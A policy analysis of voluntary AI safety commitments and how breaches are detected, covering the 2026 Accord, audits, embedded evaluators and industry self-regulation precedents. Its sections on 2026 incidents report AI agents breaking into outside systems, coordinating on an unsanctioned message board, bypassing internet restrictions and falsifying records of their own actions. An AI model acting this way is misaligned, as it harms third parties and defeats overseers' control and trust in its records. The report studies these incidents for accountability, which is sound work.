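Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The White House signatories had agreed on a list of actions, but in Seoul each company agreed to write its own safety framework, with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

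The promise not to release a model beyond a set risk threshold goes further than any other in the three joint texts. A developer that released a model beyond its own threshold for help with biological weapons would plainly have broken its word. Outsiders who read the developer's framework could agree on what counted as a breach. However, each company sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and can revise the framework afterwards.

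Letting each developer set its own thresholds also weakens their joint promise. If five developers set strict limits and a sixth sets a loose one, all six can keep their promises while the sixth releases models that the others would hold back. The strict developers then have a commercial reason to loosen their own limits.

### The Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 fits on a single page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

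1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities of models and their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
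3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The design resembles the one used in banks and listed companies, where management is not supposed to be the only judge of its own controls. It improves on the 2023 promises in two ways. It gives an outsider the job of checking a company's account of itself, which nobody had before, and it covers models in training, whereas the 2023 promise of outside red-teaming applied to public releases. Covering models in training matters because the AI agents that hacked into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests.

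The third layer is weaker than it appears, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. If a developer releases a model without an outside check of whether it helps with biological weapons, the developer can still claim to have kept the Accord, provided an auditor has confirmed that its internal monitoring runs as designed. The same release would have breached the 2023 text. The four layers also contain no threshold at which a company must hold a model back, whereas the Seoul signatories had at least agreed to set such thresholds for themselves.

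National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document also imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification. The document sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test, and it names no auditors. PYMNTS points out that companies need not publish their audit results. None of the four layers covers the security of model weights, the commitment on which companies had scored worst.

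In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects to the pact's wording. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Government lawyers would strike both words from a binding agreement, because nobody can show that a company has violated a belief. The signatories used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to establish standards.

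This criticism is a little too harsh, because the document closes by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law ever requires it. Stronger verbs would help, but the larger problem is that the text doesn't specify how good a control or an audit has to be. The companies are to decide that in their own meetings, and no official has to approve the result.

It is also unclear how far the promise extends beyond the six signatories. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text is worded as if it applied to every company that trains or deploys frontier models. Relatively few companies train these models, but many deploy them and have not signed.

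### The deadlines of December and January

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced the first dates in a statement quoted by CNA (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the signatories are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

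*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, quotes a further passage in which the companies agreed to announce by 31 December "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor alignment in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity. This commits them to publishing a plan by that date, but they can introduce the controls later.

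With these deadlines, outsiders can check parts of the Accord for the first time. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Oddly, though, the auditors arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. An auditor that starts early could help write better standards, but it would then assess controls against rules it had helped write. The announced milestones also include no date for a first audit.

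### What defenders and critics make of it

Among the signatories, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" and Google's Sundar Pichai called it "historic and consequential", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Amodei described it as a way "to win safely". He also told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion", as the Associated Press reported in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

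The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argues that a voluntary text can change as quickly as the technology, and that specialised auditors can find flaws in a company's processes before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, it says, the auditors' records would help courts tell recklessness from a true accident. The institute also sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors without a government licence. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise, so the Accord may be more enforceable than it looks. But the institute complains that the Accord leaves unclear when and how the government may intervene.

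Legal scholars were more critical. Kimberlee Weatherall, who teaches law at the University of Sydney, called the Accord "deeply unimpressive" and objected that it lets the companies decide what safety means. Jeannie Paterson, of the University of Melbourne, feared that companies policing themselves might adopt only the bare minimum of safeguards. Both spoke to the BBC, according to MercoPress. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) also objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

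Weatherall is right about the September text, which lists subjects to monitor but sets no level of safety to reach. Defenders can reply that nobody yet knows the right level and that the standards due in January will begin to define it. Those standards could answer part of her objection if the companies publish them and if they are exact enough that a company could fail to meet them. If the companies keep them private, outsiders will have no more to judge by than they had in September.

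Paterson's warning is harder to test in advance, but the way the companies write their standards gives some reason to share it. If all six have to agree, the least willing company has a veto, and the common minimum will tend to settle at a level it can accept. The Associated Press also noted that the companies already took, or had already promised, some of the steps in the Accord. A company could meet the January deadline without changing its practices.

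### Newer promises in Paris and Britain

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies endorsed a fuller text, a declaration on AI safety that the Dutch government published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the other four signatories of the Accord. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the American and Chinese governments did not endorse it either.

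The signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The developers among them promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. As written, these commitments provide for a public role and for publication, both of which the Accord lacks.

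The declaration requires developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators very little access today could argue that the declaration lets it continue to do so. The declaration includes no penalties, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce it.

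In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to ten further principles, named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles III had invited the parties to meet. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the principles as commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. That sounds too general for anyone to tell whether a company had broken them.

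Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all five of these texts in under three and a half years. The pledges overlap, and it isn't always clear whether a newer one replaces an older one. A company that promised outside red-teaming in 2023 might consider itself still bound by that pledge, or might think an audit of its controls under the Accord has replaced it. Anthropic keeps a public webpage that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers do the same.

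### A dropped pledge and several voluntary pauses

Companies also make promises in their own safety policies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

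There is a reasonable case for allowing such changes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared early commitments like these to the rough first version of a product, which a company improves as it learns. He argued that research thorough enough to justify a firm rule could take decades, and that the danger might arrive sooner. He suggested that critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they eventually resolve the open questions.

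The new condition also makes commercial sense. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing companies, a company only slightly ahead loses by slowing down while its rival races. Anthropic's old pledge required it to accept that loss, but its new policy doesn't. A government might sensibly trust a modest promise that a company is likely to keep more than an ambitious one it will probably abandon.

But the pledge was valuable because it applied when Anthropic had a lot to lose by pausing. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing and hardly needs to promise it. Anthropic decided on its own to remove the protection for cases where rivals are close behind, so a government that had planned around the pledge in January would have had to start again in March. The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic and fifteen other companies promised in Seoul, where they made no exception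 for a developer with close rivals.

Karnofsky's comparison with product development works better for revisions that make a rule more exact than for one that removes the duty to stop. Software users who dislike a new version can go back to the old one, but a government can't hold a company to a policy the company has replaced.

Later in 2026, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents had hacked into outside systems. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

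In September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The news came the day before OpenAI's president signed the Accord.

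These decisions are better evidence of how the companies behave under pressure than any of the 2023 scores. A developer gives up little by publishing a safety document, but when it delays a model it loses sales and gives its rivals time. The decisions also count against the most pessimistic view of self-regulation, that no company ever gives up anything substantial unless a law forces it to.

It is harder to tell why the companies paused. Their leaders may have been alarmed by what their agents had done. They may also have calculated that another hacking incident would bring lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, in which case they acted as a profit-seeking company would when its expected losses rise. The reason matters for predicting what they will do next, because fear of bad publicity fades as the news moves on.

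Case-by-case decisions have an advantage over written promises because engineers can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and can stop one kind of training without stopping all of it. A rule drafted in 2023 would probably not have singled out the training environments that Anthropic suspended.

But a pause of this kind gives a government little to plan with. OpenAI chose when to stop in August and when to start again. It has promised to resume the work it paused in September only when it is confident in its additional safeguards, but nobody outside the company has to agree that they are sufficient. Such pauses don't reassure competitors either. Google may find OpenAI's conduct in September encouraging, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to hold back its next dangerous model.

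The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what a government would want from a joint rule, because OpenAI acted on a bad test result before the public had access to the model. However, OpenAI both ran the tests and interpreted the results. If it had released the model anyway, outsiders might have learned of the problem only after the model had exceeded its limits somewhere else.

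## How breaches are found

In the earlier example, where a company gained 10 from a breach and lost 18 if caught, an association without fines had to catch about 56% of breaches to make cheating unprofitable. To catch a breach, someone has to record what happened, someone has to read and understand the record, and the news has to reach people who can act on it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time, so the company gains by cheating.

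Late discovery also weakens the deterrent. With the same discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 18 that starts six periods late is worth about 9.6 on the day of the breach. That is less than the gain, even if the company is certain that the breach will be discovered.

The evidence outsiders need depends on the promise. A model's release is public, so an association checking a promise about testing for biological-weapons risks mainly needs records of who ran the test, on which version of the model, and with what result. The Accord is harder to check because it also covers models in training. A pacing agreement is harder still, because the models that matter most may never go on sale, and someone watching only for new products would miss them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, found three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but had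 not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The breach shows how much a developer knew about its own models, which matters because developers can report only what they know. It doesn't show how well anyone would detect deliberate cheating, because it was an accident.

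An OpenAI team noticed around the end of May that agents were using an improvised message board and going online without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own technical account. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

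OpenAI then asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune dates this enquiry to 17 July, while Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July. The two companies spoke again on 20 July, this time about stolen credentials OpenAI had found, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) said so publicly the next day. The monitor had raised its alert 23 days before OpenAI realised this, but nobody had understood it.

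Other developers had incidents of their own. The table gives the dates for six cases.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed or reported it | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Peak on 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agents break into OpenAI's own systems | 13–19 July | OpenAI | 19 July | August |
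| Anthropic models break into three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Meta model breaks into outside systems | Before 5 August | Meta | By 5 August | 5 August |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| Incident involving a Medicare portal | June | Unclear | August | 10 September |

Anthropic's tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that the three Claude models involved ran without their normal safeguards because researchers were measuring what the models could do. The public did not hear about the Gemini test for at least three months. The Medicare case was reported at least ten weeks after the event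 and at least ten days after the developer learned of it.

Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures within about two weeks of OpenAI's. Perhaps their engineers searched old logs after the news from Hugging Face, or perhaps the companies already knew and no longer saw any point in keeping quiet. A government would want to know which, because better monitoring would fix late detection but wouldn't stop a company from withholding what it already knew.

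The table probably leaves out many incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that its attorney general alleged the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 cases of "loss of control" at the company. No court has tested that figure yet, and the state may be counting minor events. Still, the public learned of the largest breach only because the victim was a technology company with good security staff, and a small hospital might never have noticed the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reported that the company's staff stopped the intrusion two days after first noticing it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model.

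### Self-reporting and sharing among members

A company that reports on itself pays for the work, has access to everything it has recorded, and decides what to publish. Self-reporting is the cheapest way to find a breach, and the reports are sometimes quite frank. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August disclosed that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets. It also acknowledged that OpenAI's training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack, which a company that cared only about its image would have left out.

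But OpenAI was under heavy pressure by then. The victim had already made the attack public, rival executives were asking questions, and Alabama's attorney general had just issued a subpoena. An association needs companies to be equally frank about incidents that nobody else has noticed, when they could stay silent without consequence. The risk of lawsuits also discourages frankness, because a full public account gives evidence to people who may sue. Regulators can partly offset this by treating a concealed incident much more harshly than a reported one.

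Sharing information among members of an industry group lets only a few more companies learn of a breach. The Frontier Model Forum's members fund its information-sharing agreement through their dues, and each sees only what a rival chooses to send. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, is not a member, so the agreement gave OpenAI no channel for warning it. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI, and that neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack. Whether or not those executives worked for Forum members, they evidently hadn't got the details they needed in private.

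The agreement is better suited to sharing news of a common danger, such as a new jailbreak, than to catching a member that has broken a rule. It would expose a company that skipped its biological-weapons test only if that company sent its competitors evidence of the breach.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor examines a company's records for a limited period and reports what it finds. The clearest example is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach by two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

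The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers as well. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

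They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how an automated program would score their test, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Some agents had also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale tampering but couldn't rule it out. Auditors of AI companies therefore have to consider whether agents, as well as managers, have altered the records.

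The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate most of their reading to AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, and it made errors that they took some time to catch. They had no specific evidence that it had deliberately misled them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They could not have done the work in the time available without its help.

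OpenAI originally invited them for two days, during which they saw only about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and the larger dataset led them to revise their account substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra days, but the decision was its own. A less cooperative company could have stopped after two days, and the public would have received a much less thorough report.

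OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions at the start. These left out the ones a government would care about most: whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were any good. The Decoder reported that METR had said an investigation into root causes could take weeks or months, so a six-day visit could not reasonably be expected to answer these questions. The report establishes what the agents did, but gives a government very little basis for judging whether OpenAI had kept its promises about controlling them.

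Auditors can also test the reasoning in a company's own safety reports. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report on AI that automates AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey (METR 2026). It published this criticism even though it needed Anthropic's cooperation. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and, according to METR, discovered several new vulnerabilities.

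Redactions are a harder problem. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

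In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what had caused the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a public agency whose officials have a legal duty of confidentiality. An association could require auditors to write a full report for the government and a redacted version for everyone else.

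### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic for the long term, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Unlike a visiting auditor, an embedded evaluator can see a problem develop and doesn't have to know in advance which records to ask for. Someone with access to OpenAI's security alerts on 27 June might have asked why the test was still running.

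In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

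METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish freely. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Outside scrutiny of a promise to check for biological weapons is therefore weaker than it might seem if the specialists who find a problem need the company's consent to make it public.

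OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers saw internal code and documents, always with an escort, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public got a broad summary in which the researchers could not say what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

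On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with staff contacts that OpenAI approves |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run in the first phase |
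| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's and Transluce's pilots with OpenAI are serious projects. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six and Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not to leave out a finding simply because it is unfavourable. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to work on site. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027.

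Even so, the terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The assessors also can't read the internal messaging system where employees discuss problems. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). AI companies also reasonably worry that an evaluator might later take their secrets to a rival.

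The four projects study how OpenAI's models behave. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and this is the most important gap in their coverage. If OpenAI skipped a test it had promised to run, an assessor might happen to notice, but nobody is responsible for checking.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what a government needs, because METR is to assess the company's practices as well as its models. But the arrangement is only a few weeks old, and Anthropic could presumably end it. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have made a less demanding commitment under the Accord, which is to have an external auditor or evaluator.

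### Government testing

When a government tests a model itself, taxpayers pay, and the testers have no commercial reason to please the developer. They may also have classified knowledge of weapons that private evaluators lack. But in the United States, government testers need the developer's consent. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before public release, apparently in response to the models' hacking abilities, as Crowell & Moring noted. The reviews began in August.

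This scheme could help with the biological-weapons promise, because a developer that agreed to a review could not release an untested model without officials knowing. It would have done little about that summer's breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all happened during internal testing. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only, so a review that starts when a company prepares a release would not have covered it. Government testers would have to see models earlier, or at least receive reports of what happened in tests.

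Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models in cooperation with developers. It publishes reports on some incidents, which lets other developers learn from them. Wijk and colleagues cite one such report when they note that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards. Some commentators claim that the institute temporarily lost access to models. This is unconfirmed, but a developer that gives access voluntarily can also withdraw it, perhaps just before a test produces embarrassing results.

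If a company withdrew from voluntary testing, officials who had tested all its models for two years would notice when the next one didn't arrive. They would not get this signal if companies had submitted models irregularly from the start, so a voluntary scheme works better when each developer commits in advance to submit every model above a set capability level.

### Employees who speak up

Employees know more about a company than any visiting inspector, and they can report a breach without the company's consent. They aren't paid to do this and may lose their jobs for it. They usually can't publish internal documents, so outsiders often have to judge their claims without seeing the evidence.

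In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

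Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since an employee who passes on trade secrets breaks a reasonable rule even if he means well. Either way, other employees will say less if they believe that talking to an evaluator can get them fired.

The rules for OpenAI's assessors add to this problem. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules protect the company against rumour and error, but they also prevent an employee who knows about a skipped test from telling the assessors in confidence. An association that wanted such reports would need to let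 employees contact somebody their employer doesn't control.

### Can a company choose and pay its own auditor?

Under the Accord, each signatory picks its own external auditor, which the Cato Institute considers an advantage. But an auditor that depends on a client for its next contract may avoid upsetting that client. Both views seem plausible, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

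*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have yearly audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system, in which they picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated a sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

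Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to learn the truth.

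The same auditing firms reported more truthfully in the reformed system than they did for plants that had hired them directly, so dishonest firms don't explain the result. This suggests that an association can't solve the problem just by choosing auditors with good reputations.

A defender of the Accord could reply that environmental auditors in Gujarat competed for small fees and had little public reputation to lose, whereas METR's influence depends almost entirely on people believing it. The defender could add that the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random rather than from repeated measurements or better pay, and that deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release leaves more room for honest experts to disagree than measuring the concentration of smoke from a chimney.

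The last point is also an argument for random assignment, because an auditor who distorts a judgement is much harder to catch than one who distorts a measurement that somebody else can repeat. Conflicts of interest could therefore do more damage in AI, where audits depend more on judgement, than they did in Gujarat. The small number of qualified evaluators is a better objection to copying the experiment, because random assignment achieves little if only two or three organisations can do the work.

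Some evaluators avoid the problem of fees by refusing them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models. Anthropic, by contrast, directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence, including financial independence from the company, as something an evaluator needs. Accenture may do excellent technical work, but its financial ties to Anthropic are hard to reconcile with that standard.

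Refusing payment does not remove every conflict of interest. METR depends on access much as a commercial auditor depends on fees, because it can't do its work if companies stop inviting it. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders into future investigations, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

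An arrangement like Gujarat's could remedy both kinds of dependence. The developers could pay into a common fund, somebody other than the audited company could appoint the evaluator, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. A company that disliked a report could not then cut off the evaluator's income or choose a friendlier evaluator the next year. An industry association could collect the money, but if its board appointed the evaluators, the audited companies would still be choosing them together. In Gujarat, somebody outside the industry appointed the auditors, and the reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down.

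## What happens to a member that breaks the rules

If an evaluator proves that one of six developers released a model without the promised check for biological-weapons risks, the other five have to respond. Two American industries faced this problem after disasters. The chemical makers adopted a common code after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal and expelled nobody during the code's first decade. The nuclear utilities set up a body of inspectors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and a utility that ignored the inspectors could get into trouble with its peers, its insurer and a federal regulator.

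### The chemical industry's code

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In the industry's polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Nash, who compared the codes of American trade associations, found that associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that people thought lacked self-control, couldn't be trusted or were inherently unsafe.

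In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what a company had to organise, but not how much pollution it had to cut. Each company set its own targets, and it could satisfy the pollution code with a scheme to save office paper. It also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it never expelled any.

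King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members polluted less as a result. The study used the toxic emissions reports that American factories above a certain size must file with the government, and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

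The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. They measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level and averaged the results for each company.

Large companies, well-known companies and those that mainly made chemicals were more likely to belong to the programme, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted heavily for their size and branch were also more likely to belong. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that removed lasting differences between companies. However, that model could detect an effect only through the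 few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that the programme hadn't helped, but much less sure that it had done harm.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme drew campaigners' and neighbours' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more carefully and so only seemed to pollute more.

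Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to learn from others, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that influence a company's decision to join but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow may find membership cheaper or more useful. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also belongs to a member company, even though the New Jersey officials have no power over it.

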